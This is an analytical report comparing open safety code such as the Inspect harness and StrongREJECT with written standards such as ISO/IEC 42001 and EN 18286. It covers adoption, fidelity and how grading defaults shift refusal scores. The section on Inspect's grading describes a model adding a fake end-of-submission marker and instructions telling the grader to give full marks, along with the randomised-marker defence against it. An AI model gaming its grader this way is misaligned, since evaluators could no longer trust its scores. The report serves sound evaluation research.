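# Open reference implementations as a way to spread AI safety practices

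## What reference implementations are and how a practice spreads

A reference implementation is working code published to show how to carry out a method or standard. In AI safety, companies, governments and nonprofits publish a good deal of such code, including programs that test a model and score its answers, tools that attack a system to find its weak points, and filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also publish documents recommending much the same activities. It is an open question whether the code or the documents lead more organisations to adopt safety practices, and which leads them to carry out those practices better.

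NIST, the US standards institute, suggests in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that developers check whether their systems "properly handle" requests that could lead to improper, malicious or unlawful use. The entry lists some kinds of misuse, such as extortion, cyber-attacks and weapons creation, but gives no further detail. A developer who wants to comply still has to pick the queries, decide how many are enough, find someone or something to judge the answers, and define "properly".

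Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* is a software package for the same job. The user installs it and types one command that names the model to test. The software then sends that model 324 requests that a safe model ought to refuse. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the user picks another, records whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale. The score for an answer is

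$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

so a refusal gets 0, a compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 3.5, and the worst possible result is 5.

These defaults make many choices for the user, and some are easy to miss. With no settings changed, the package sends its requests without a jailbreak (wording that tricks a model out of its refusals). NIST lists a separate action for regularly evaluating whether people can get around a system's safety measures. Someone who runs the one command has started on the first action but not the second, though they may well think they have covered both because the package's title includes the phrase "susceptibility to jailbreak attacks".

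Newer guidance does not necessarily fill the gap. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, says that evaluators can automate refusal testing but leaves the subject out of scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

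### Terms

A *safety practice* is something an organisation repeatedly does to reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing every model before release. A *written standard* is a document that sets out what organisations should do, whether it is legally binding, like the EU AI Act, or voluntary, like NIST's guidance.

*Reference implementation* has a narrower official meaning than the one above. NIST's glossary entry *Reference Implementation* limits the term to an implementation of a standard that serves as "a definitive interpretation" of the requirements, and adds that the code may or may not be as good as a commercial product. Much AI safety code doesn't implement a standard. The StrongREJECT package, for example, implements a research paper. The looser sense is the useful one here, but its drawback is that there may be no agreed text for deciding which is right when the code and the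 developer's intentions disagree.

A *library* is code that other programs use. In the press release *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the British government called Inspect, its platform for testing models, a library and said it would allow "a consistent approach" to evaluations around the world. Teams that use a library without changing it can get corrections from the original project, the *upstream*, by updating, but those that make a *fork*, a separate copy, have to maintain it themselves, and some don't.

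A *default* is what software does when its user changes no settings. According to its documentation, Inspect, which UK AISI built, writes a log of each evaluation to a folder by default, so users keep records without having decided to. A default can also narrow a practice. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* measures exaggerated caution, meaning refusals of harmless requests. It has a "safe" and an "unsafe" set of prompts but runs only the safe set by default, so a model that answers everything would do very well.

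### Code to read, code to run, and model weights

People use "open code" for things that have little in common once somebody tries to use them.

Some code exists mainly for people to read. NIST's *Call for Proposals* for its competition to find quantum-resistant cryptography required two versions of every entry: a reference implementation to help people understand the algorithm, in which clarity mattered more than efficiency, and an optimized one to demonstrate performance. Even so, *Improving Software Quality in Cryptography Standardization Projects* reports that many of the submitted implementations were of poor quality, and that researchers had to spend significant time cleaning them up before they could experiment with them.

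Other code is used directly. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) describes a nonprofit that offers "ready-to-deploy" software to the engineers who police online platforms, so they don't have to write each tool from scratch. A program can also be both a reference and a working tool. CPython, for example, is the reference implementation of the Python language and also the version most people run. AI safety tests are often like this, because testers tend to run the published code as it is, whether or not it was written for that.

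Anyone can download and run released model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, point out that humans cannot read weights as they read source code, and that a licence to modify them is worth little to someone who can't afford the computing power. Releasing a model also doesn't spread safe behaviour. *If open source is to win, it must go public (2025)* observes that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones. Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are also released as weights, so a user can measure their mistakes but can't find and fix a faulty line of code.

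### Speed, reach and fidelity

"Spread" also covers three things. *Speed* is how quickly a practice gets from its authors to the organisations that should follow it. *Reach* is the share of those organisations that have adopted it. *Fidelity* is how closely their use of it matches what its authors intended.

Public health researchers make a similar distinction. *Operationalizing the RE-AIM framework to evaluate the impact of multi-sector partnerships* describes their RE-AIM framework, which separates adoption (the percentage of possible organisations and staff that agree to take part) from implementation (how far they deliver the programme as intended). RE-AIM uses "reach" for individual participants, so its "adoption" is closer to what this report calls reach.

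Fidelity is kept separate because nobody can interpret a failure without measuring it. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) notes that if a programme has no effect and nobody measured how faithfully staff delivered it, the fault could lie in the idea or in the delivery. Poor delivery is common. The paper cites a violence-prevention programme that achieved high fidelity in a little over half of cases, and a residential treatment programme for adolescents in which staff spent about half the required time on the prescribed activities.

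The obvious way to combine adoption and fidelity is to multiply them. *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women*, a study of a programme in Zambia, similarly describes impact under RE-AIM as a product of five interacting factors. For example, a hypothetical practice that 80% of developers adopt at 50% fidelity would score 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. A version that only 40% adopt, at 95% fidelity, would score almost the same, 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.

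The multiplication gives wide, careless adoption the same value as narrow, careful adoption, which is a reason to doubt it. It treats half a practice as worth half the benefit, and many practices don't work like that. Carroll and colleagues distinguish "essential" components, without which a programme cannot achieve its goals however well staff deliver the rest. A refusal test might have five: suitable prompts, the right version of the model, a scorer that works, someone who reads the results, and someone who can hold up the release. A company with only the first four would score 80% on a checklist and still release a model that failed the test, because no one could hold it up.

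Assume that all five are essential and that each adopter gets each one right independently, with probability equal to the fidelity figure. The chance of getting all five right is then 0.5⁵ (about 0.03) in the first case and 0.95⁵ (about 0.77) in the second. Multiplying by reach gives 0.025 and 0.31, so the two cases, which were nearly tied, now differ by a factor of about twelve.

This seems to favour code, if code is what produces the higher fidelity, but it assumes independence, which is probably too optimistic for shared code. Organisations that run the same package with the same defaults will tend to leave out the same thing. If the missing 5% is one essential element, and every organisation lacks it, the 0.38 falls to zero.

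Carroll and colleagues cite a study of guidelines for family doctors in which detailed, clear recommendations were almost twice as likely to be followed as vague ones, according to the doctors' own reports. This favours reference implementations, since code is about as specific as an instruction can get. But the study only compared written guidelines with each other, which suggests that carefully rewriting a vague standard would achieve part of the gain without any software.

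*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models from November 2022 to November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run the published code, giving up on anything that still failed after four hours. Only 39% ran without modification. The paper's percentages are consistent with a base of all 31 benchmarks, including four with no public repository, so the share among those with code is probably nearer 44%. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code had more citations, but citations were not linked to having code that needed repairs or to the usual measures of code quality.

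Benchmarks whose code runs therefore seem to spread further, if citations reflect adoption. Citations are only a rough measure, because well-known authors also attracted more of them, and a researcher citing a benchmark is not the same as a company using it before every release. The study's findings on fidelity are less encouraging. When OpenAI changed its Python library, benchmarks that had not specified a version could stop working. Users then had to patch the code in their own ways, so Chu and colleagues warn that scores from different papers may not be comparable.

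### What code can and cannot carry

NIST's guidance includes some actions that software can carry out and others that it can't. Software can run adversarial tests on a schedule, filter a model's outputs and keep logs. NIST recommends its own program, Dioptra, for testing, so a written standard and code can be used together.

Other actions on the list have no software equivalent. NIST wants organisations to "establish and empower" interdisciplinary teams, to share test results with whoever has authority to approve a release, and to document how public feedback was used in "go" or "no-go" decisions. It also wants them to verify that the people who run structured feedback exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model.

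A log can inform the person approving a release, and a script can block publication of a model that scores above some threshold. But people choose the threshold and can switch the script off, and whether anyone else in the company could stop them depends on who reports to whom. Khan describes the same division between tools and decisions at ROOST, which supplies tools and leaves each platform to write its own rules. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of spread, because they count organisations that have a test even if the result never changes a decision.

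### The case for open safety tooling, and an objection

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for open safety tools. It contains the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024.

The argument starts with developers who build products on somebody else's model, since they are often the last link between a safety policy and what a system does. Developers who rent a closed model usually get some content filtering with it, while those who use an open model have to assemble filters and tests from scattered tools, many of which duplicate one another or don't work together. That takes time and therefore money. Regulation can push developers to do this work anyway, but the authors call making it cheaper "another powerful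 lever". Outsiders can also inspect open tools, and developers who use them stay in control when a supplier unexpectedly changes a model. As precedent, the authors cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Many of the people making this case build or fund open tools, and the proceedings do not measure whether free tools led anyone to test more. They do acknowledge the tools' defects, citing research that found that many tools in an OECD catalogue of trustworthy-AI tools rely on faulty or discredited metrics. They also observe that developers favour filters and similar measures partly because these fit into existing work without major changes, and that some may prefer simple red-teaming because its findings are easier to fix. If that is right, the practices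 most likely to spread are those that take the least effort to adopt.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* also objects that evaluations and tools that volunteers contribute often end up benefiting large firms with closed models. That may well be unfair to the volunteers, but it is a success for the spread of a safety practice, since those firms are among the organisations that most need to test.

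The objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering developed for aircraft, cars and other complex machinery. Engineers in this field treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and rules, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Paris and Rismani apply this to openness. They separate the *properties* of a release (its licence, the files available), the *actions* it affords (using, modifying, sharing) and the *effects* people want from it, and they argue that each can fail to lead to the next. In their fictional example, an organisation releases every part of a language model for a minority dialect. The community may still gain no autonomy, because it lacks the money to adapt the model or doesn't know that "open source" means it is allowed to.

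They argue for the benefits of openness in general and offer no data, but their argument applies easily to safety tools. The StrongREJECT code is public, though running it as supplied requires access to a commercial model for grading. A bad score protects someone only if it changes what the developer does next.

François and colleagues would accept most of this, since they write that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models. The remaining disagreement is about what holds developers back. If they skip tests because testing is laborious, free working code removes the obstacle. Chu and colleagues found a link between runnable code and citations, which is modest support for that explanation, at least among researchers. But easier tests will not help if developers already run them and release the model regardless of the results. In that case, the pressure has to come from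 the law, customers or inside the company.

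## How quickly and closely written AI safety standards are followed

The usual alternative to shared code is a written standard. The record so far shows fairly well how long AI standards take to write, but much less clearly how closely anyone follows them.

### From proposal to certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, publish the best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI.

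A standard like this starts as a proposal, which national standards bodies have three months to vote on under ISO's rules. The proposal goes ahead if a simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members approve it and at least five of them actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it and vote on a final version.

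NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework, the parent document of the generative AI guidance discussed above, more quickly. It asked for public comments in July 2021 and published the framework about eighteen months later, in January 2023. NIST could probably move faster because the framework is voluntary and no other country had to agree to it.

The European standards for the EU AI Act need an extra step because they have legal effect. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. EU product laws state "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee dates from June 2021. The committee writes a draft, which goes through a public "enquiry" and normally a formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks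 the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove any violation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

So far, one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, is known to have completed this process. The table compares it with ISO/IEC 42001.

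| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins, or the Commission requests it | 26 August 2020 | 22 May 2023 |
| Draft goes out for comment | 9 November 2022 | 30 October 2025 |
| Final approval closes | 1 December 2023 | 11 June 2026 |
| Standards bodies publish or adopt it | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity begins | does not apply | 14 October 2026 |

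ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard prEN 18286 each took more than three years, and more than two of those years passed before outsiders had a draft to comment on. The final vote on ISO/IEC 42001 lasted only eight weeks. The dates for ISO/IEC 42001 come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* and the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). For prEN 18286, three iTeh Standards catalogue entries (*M/593*, *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*) cover the steps up to approval, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* covers the rest.

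Organisations also have more to do after a standard is published. One that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to buy the document (51 pages, 225 Swiss francs; ISO, 2023), set up the management system and have an outside body audit it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that in November 2024, eleven months after publication, it became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate. The certificate covered four AI services, and the first follow-up audit, a year later, produced no findings. The special rules for auditors came out only in July 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025), so the earliest certificates predate them.

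There seems to be no good figure for how widely the standard is used. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and similar catalogue pages list firms that offer certification, but not how many customers those firms have. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate counts for 16 management standards, including 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST doesn't certify anyone against its framework, so there are no certificates to count.

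### Late standards and postponed duties

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission about "significant delays". The Commission responded with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, by 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the standards bodies had already said in April that the work would probably run into 2026.

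In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard approved at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote. Comments from that enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. These measures gave up some of the consultation that is supposed to justify the slow pace.

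EN 18286 has been completed, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May 2026. The logging standard reached its enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date in the iTeh Standards catalogue, which lists publication for May 2027. Such dates can also move earlier, as happened with EN 18286, which the catalogue once listed for January 2027.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) gives the original dates as August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed uses such as law enforcement, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks. An amending law that the EU adopted in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen and twelve months.

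The official texts attribute this partly to missing standards. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), also cited missing guidance and compliance tools, and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, which suggests that it saw their absence as the main obstacle, but the final law has fixed dates. Recital 40 of that law cites the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" together with the late appointment of national authorities. Recital 2, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also lists late standards before late national arrangements.

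None of these texts shows how much each cause contributed to the delay, and the Commission carried out no impact assessment for the proposal. The Commission was already pursuing a wider campaign to lighten regulation, so there might have been some postponement even if every standard had been finished on time. Late standards were clearly a substantial reason for the delay, but it would be an overstatement to attribute all sixteen months to them.

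The duties could have applied without the standards, because following them is only one way to demonstrate compliance. The legislators decided that general requirements without technical detail would be too expensive to follow. Working code might have supplied some of that detail sooner, but countries would still have had to appoint national authorities, and using the code would not have given anyone a presumption of conformity. Another written standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not fill the gap either. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

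### How well companies kept a written promise

Documents can be written quickly if they are short and vague. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept a three-page list of eight voluntary commitments, including red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses), protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments and evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged about 40%.

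Companies can follow the wording of a red-teaming commitment without carrying it out in full. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests that covered every risk on the White House's list. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this category, 17% and 22.9%, but only the first can be right. Three companies had the highest score, meeting two of the three indicators. Amazon and Google were the only others above zero, so they must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

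The commitment on marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but half the companies got full marks only because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Unusually, this commitment has a detailed technical specification, from an industry coalition called C2PA, and the six companies on the coalition's steering committee all scored 100%. This doesn't show that technical detail produces compliance, because these companies helped to run the coalition and may have been keen on the practice anyway. All 16 companies also met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they have reason to do without a specification because it advertises their products.

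The scores measure published evidence, so a company that protects its weights and says nothing about it gets a zero. Wang and colleagues were generous in other ways, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. They also had no baseline from before the promise, and some of the 53% is surely work the companies would have done without promising the White House anything.

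The scoring also gives a rough measure of how unclear the text was. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but with an average score near 50%, two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and the rest to uneven documentation. If two people using the same rubric can't agree on whether a company has "empowered" its safety team, the company is unlikely to be sure either.

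Wang and colleagues also review similar scorecards, including one that assessed companies against NIST's framework. These almost always found large differences between companies, and all of them had the same lack of information about what happens inside the companies.

### What developers further down the chain do

Most organisations that use AI build on someone else's model, and public scorecards of the big laboratories don't cover them. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 developers who build on others' models and a survey of another 86. Survey respondents rated how much effort they put into various safety practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

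| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of datasets | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 3.24 |
| Testing the model's safety | 3.07 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 2.86 |

These numbers are respectable, but they are self-reported, and the interviews show that self-reports are a poor measure of how closely developers follow the standards. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees could truthfully say that they tested their models, but one of them only picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, while others combined automated scores with human review.

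Unclear text is part of the problem. In the survey, 79% agreed that it is hard to work out what safety policies require. One interviewee's rules forbade "untrusted" third-party libraries without defining the term, so the developers had to decide for themselves. But 85% also agreed that benchmarks and evaluation methods are lacking, 83% that they are short of people, and 74% that they are short of money and time. These answers suggest that developers would welcome both clearer documents and better tools. The survey doesn't show which would help more, because at least 64% of respondents agreed with each obstacle on the list.

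Gao and colleagues then classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Half involved unreliable models, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on a system's output. The surveyed developers had rated irresponsible or unintended use as their least important concern. The incidents come from other people's products, so they can't show that these developers' practices failed, but they do show a limit on what testing tools can achieve. In one typical case of irresponsible or unintended use, an employer automates layoffs with no human check, which a better test of the model wouldn't necessarily prevent.

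### What a document can do that code cannot

Responsibility for an AI system has to be assigned in a written text. The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Osborne explains that suppliers of free open-source tools don't have to give the provider written documentation. So if a provider tests a high-risk system with Inspect, one of the open tools that Osborne recommends, the duty to comply stays with the provider. The Act also requires the most powerful general-purpose models to be evaluated with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't specify which tools to use.

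Written rules also bind people who would rather not follow them. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law, and a customer can require a certificate in a contract. Company rules work the same way on a smaller scale. Encryption software is free, but company policy made its use compulsory for one of Gao and colleagues' interviewees, who had to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another interviewee, in a small team, had only a verbal agreement that devices with sensitive data would stay in the office.

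Written standards can also cover a wider range of systems than a reference implementation. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42001 suits organisations of any size in any industry because it deals with how they manage AI, not the details of particular applications. It can apply to a hospital that buys diagnostic software and a bank that builds a chatbot, whereas the StrongREJECT package could test the chatbot but not a system that reads X-rays. The drawback of this breadth is the lack of "concrete action suggestions" that Gao and colleagues complain about. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promises a "practical and structured framework" for meeting the AI Act, but EN 18286 is also about quality management in every sector, and a developer will still need to find the actual tests elsewhere.

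Finally, a text can state what a practice is for, so people can judge the code against that purpose. For example, the lack of jailbreaks in StrongREJECT's default settings counts as a gap only because NIST asks developers to test for them in its guidance. The European standards should make such checks easier. Each standard cited in the Official Journal will have an annex mapping its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the Commission has requested "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The White House commitments had no such annex or criteria, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score companies.

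### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares a document with a program for the same practice, and neither do the earlier studies of benchmark code and doctors' guidelines. Wang et al. and Gao et al. looked at what companies and developers do, whatever the reason.

A proper test would take a single practice, such as checking before each release whether users can get round a model's refusals, and randomly assign companies to four groups. One group would get a short, general document and another a detailed one. The other two would get the same documents plus a software package that carries out the detailed document's instructions. If the test compared only a general document with a package, any advantage of the package might come simply from its greater detail.

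Researchers would record what each company did before the trial and again some months afterwards. Suppose that the package raises adoption from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of companies needed with the package, and again without it, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

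or 188 in total, provided that the package helps about equally with either document. Finding them would be the hard part. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 13 turned up for a one-hour interview. At that rate the trial would need nearly 10,000 invitations, and it asks for much more than an hour.

The researchers should measure how closely companies follow the practice across every company they assigned, scoring non-adopters as zero. If they counted only adopters, an easy package may attract less committed companies, which would lower its average even if it made every company more careful. The researchers should also record which elements each company leaves out and whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

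The trial would have to start before the package became public, because afterwards the other groups could download it too. A cheaper option is to track what companies do as new standards come out, comparing standards that come with code to those that don't. The European logging standard would suit this, because there is still time to record what companies do before it is published. But people tend to write code first for the practices that are easiest to automate, and those would probably have spread faster even without it.

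## Evaluation harnesses: turning a testing method into code

Until somebody runs such a trial, the closest substitute is to examine a piece of safety code and see which decisions its users inherit. An evaluation harness suits this because it turns a whole testing method into software. It gives a model a set of tasks, records the answers and scores them.

One example is Inspect, the harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. People can write their own tests for it or run ready-made ones from Inspect Evals, the collection that includes the StrongREJECT and XSTest packages.

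### The parts of a test

A test in Inspect starts with a *dataset*, usually a table with two columns. The "input" column holds the prompts, and the "target" column holds either the right answers or guidance for grading. The worked example in *Inspect*, the introduction to UK AISI's documentation, uses short stories about people moving objects between rooms, with targets such as "pantry". Inspect fixes the table's format, but the user decides almost everything about its contents, including which requests to include, how many, and in which languages.

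A *solver* then gets an answer out of the model. The simplest one sends the prompt and collects the reply. Others prompt the model to reason step by step or criticise its first answer, or let it work through a long task. Users choose among the solvers Inspect supplies and can chain several together. Someone testing refusals has to decide at this point whether to send each request plainly or wrap it in a jailbreak.

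Tests of agents (models that take actions as well as answering questions) also need *tools* and a *sandbox*. The OECD's catalogue entry *Inspect* lists tools for running commands and Python code, editing text, using the web and operating a computer. The sandbox is an isolated environment, often a Docker container, where a model's code can run without touching the tester's own machine. The user chooses the tools and the strength of the isolation, but Inspect's defaults also provide some protection. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, since October 2026 Inspect has blocked Docker sandboxes from writing to the tester's own folders unless the user opts in.

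The *scorer* turns each answer into a grade. Some scorers compare text. Others send the answer to a grader, which is a model with instructions for marking it. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the defaults. The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. The grader marks each answer correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. It runs at its provider's default settings, so it may mark the same borderline answer differently on another run.

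Inspect's grading code also guards against a model ending its answer with a fake "end of submission" marker and then adding instructions that tell the grader to give it full marks. The default template puts a random code in the real markers, and generates the code only after the model has answered. A written standard would probably never mention this problem, and a developer writing a grader from scratch could easily overlook it.

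For refusal tests, however, users still have to make the most important decision, which is what counts as a refusal, because Inspect has no built-in definition. These tests often have no single right answer to put in the target column, so UK AISI advises users to write the grading rule into the template.

Inspect writes a *log* with the model's answers, the scores and the grader's explanations. Users can later apply a different scorer to the same log without running the tested model again. They still have to decide whether to have someone read the log and whether to publish it.

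### One set of answers, six refusal rates

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests. The model refuses 150, partly complies with 30 (say, by declining to write a phishing email but explaining what makes one convincing) and fully complies with 20. The company's written policy is to "measure refusals".

If the grading rule accepts only outright refusals, the refusal rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%. If it accepts anything short of full compliance, the rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%. A third tester might switch on partial credit, which Inspect counts as half a point by default, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. That gives 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. All three testers followed the policy without altering Inspect's code.

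The denominator can also change. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, because the tested model is at fault. But if the grader's reply contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves that answer out of the average. If the grader refuses to grade 10 of the 20 fully compliant answers because of their objectionable content, those 10 are left out.

| Grading rule | Grader marks all 200 | Grader declines 10 harmful answers |
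|---|---|---|
| Only outright refusals count | 150/200 = 75% | 150/190 = 79% |
| Partial compliance counts half | 165/200 = 82.5% | 165/190 = 87% |
| Anything short of full compliance counts | 180/200 = 90% | 180/190 = 95% |

Leaving out answers that the grader failed to mark is sensible for most tests, since a grader's failure isn't evidence about the model. In a refusal test, however, the answers that a grader declines to mark are probably among the most harmful, so leaving them out makes the model look safer.

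Model graders sometimes refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese-language model, found that Claude, used as a grader, refused to score two of the six safety items whatever the tested model had answered. The report had been giving an average over the other four items without saying so. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one grader declined a quarter of the items in a set, while another given identical prompts declined none. Inspect records how many answers went unscored, but that helps only if people report the number along with the percentage.

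Inspect's general-purpose labels can also produce misleading scores. A scorer can label a refusal "no answer", which is worth zero by default. That default suits a mathematics test, but in a test where the model should refuse, it would give the safest model the lowest score.

Real graders disagree mainly on partial answers like those in the example. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that graders' results were almost perfectly correlated (0.990) on how often models refuse harmless requests, but the correlation was only 0.356 on how often models comply with harmful ones. The disagreements were concentrated in answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

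*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found something similar when it varied the rules for labelling answers. The share counted as something other than a refusal rose from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share counted as full compliance stayed at about 22%. Graders also differed by a factor of 22 to 86 in how much full compliance they found. Excluding some weak, small graders reduced this to a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. Even a capable grader may be too lenient. People found full compliance in 27% and 28% of the answers in two collections, while the paper's reference grader found it in 17% and 15%.

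The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study of a jailbreak whose measured success rate, using a rule-based grader, was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a grader based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### When different code runs the same benchmark

Most of the evidence on differences between implementations comes from tests of knowledge and skill, not safety. But these tests use the same kind of code as safety tests, and they usually have agreed right answers, which makes it easier to see when the code is responsible for a difference.

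In the best-known case, from 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The leaderboard used a harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all ran MMLU. The original code, from Berkeley, took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. Stanford's HELM required the model to produce the right letter as its next piece of text, so a model that gave some other word a higher probability got no credit. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their wording.

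| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with EleutherAI's code and fell behind Falcon-40B, while Falcon-7B rose from about the level of guessing (0.25) to well above it. All three programs are reasonable interpretations of "give the model this multiple-choice test". Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original.

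Small differences in wording now seem to matter less, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and finds that they use different prompts and default settings. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

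The *scaffold*, the software that runs an agent, matters much more. It supplies the agent's prompts and tools and controls when the agent tries again or stops. In Inspect, it would be part of the solver. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, reports larger gaps. On a short version of the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems with one scaffold and 34% with another. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, six leading models scored within five points of each other when they all used the same scaffold, but changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%. Zhang and colleagues are arguing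 for a position, so they had reason to pick striking cases. They limit their claim to long tasks, which include a test of whether an agent will carry out a harmful project but not a refusal test with one question and one answer.

The company that hosts the model can also affect the result. Epoch AI ran the same open models through several hosting companies and found that some returned errors, cut answers short or, in one case, ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. A harness that counts these failures as wrong answers is partly measuring the hosting service.

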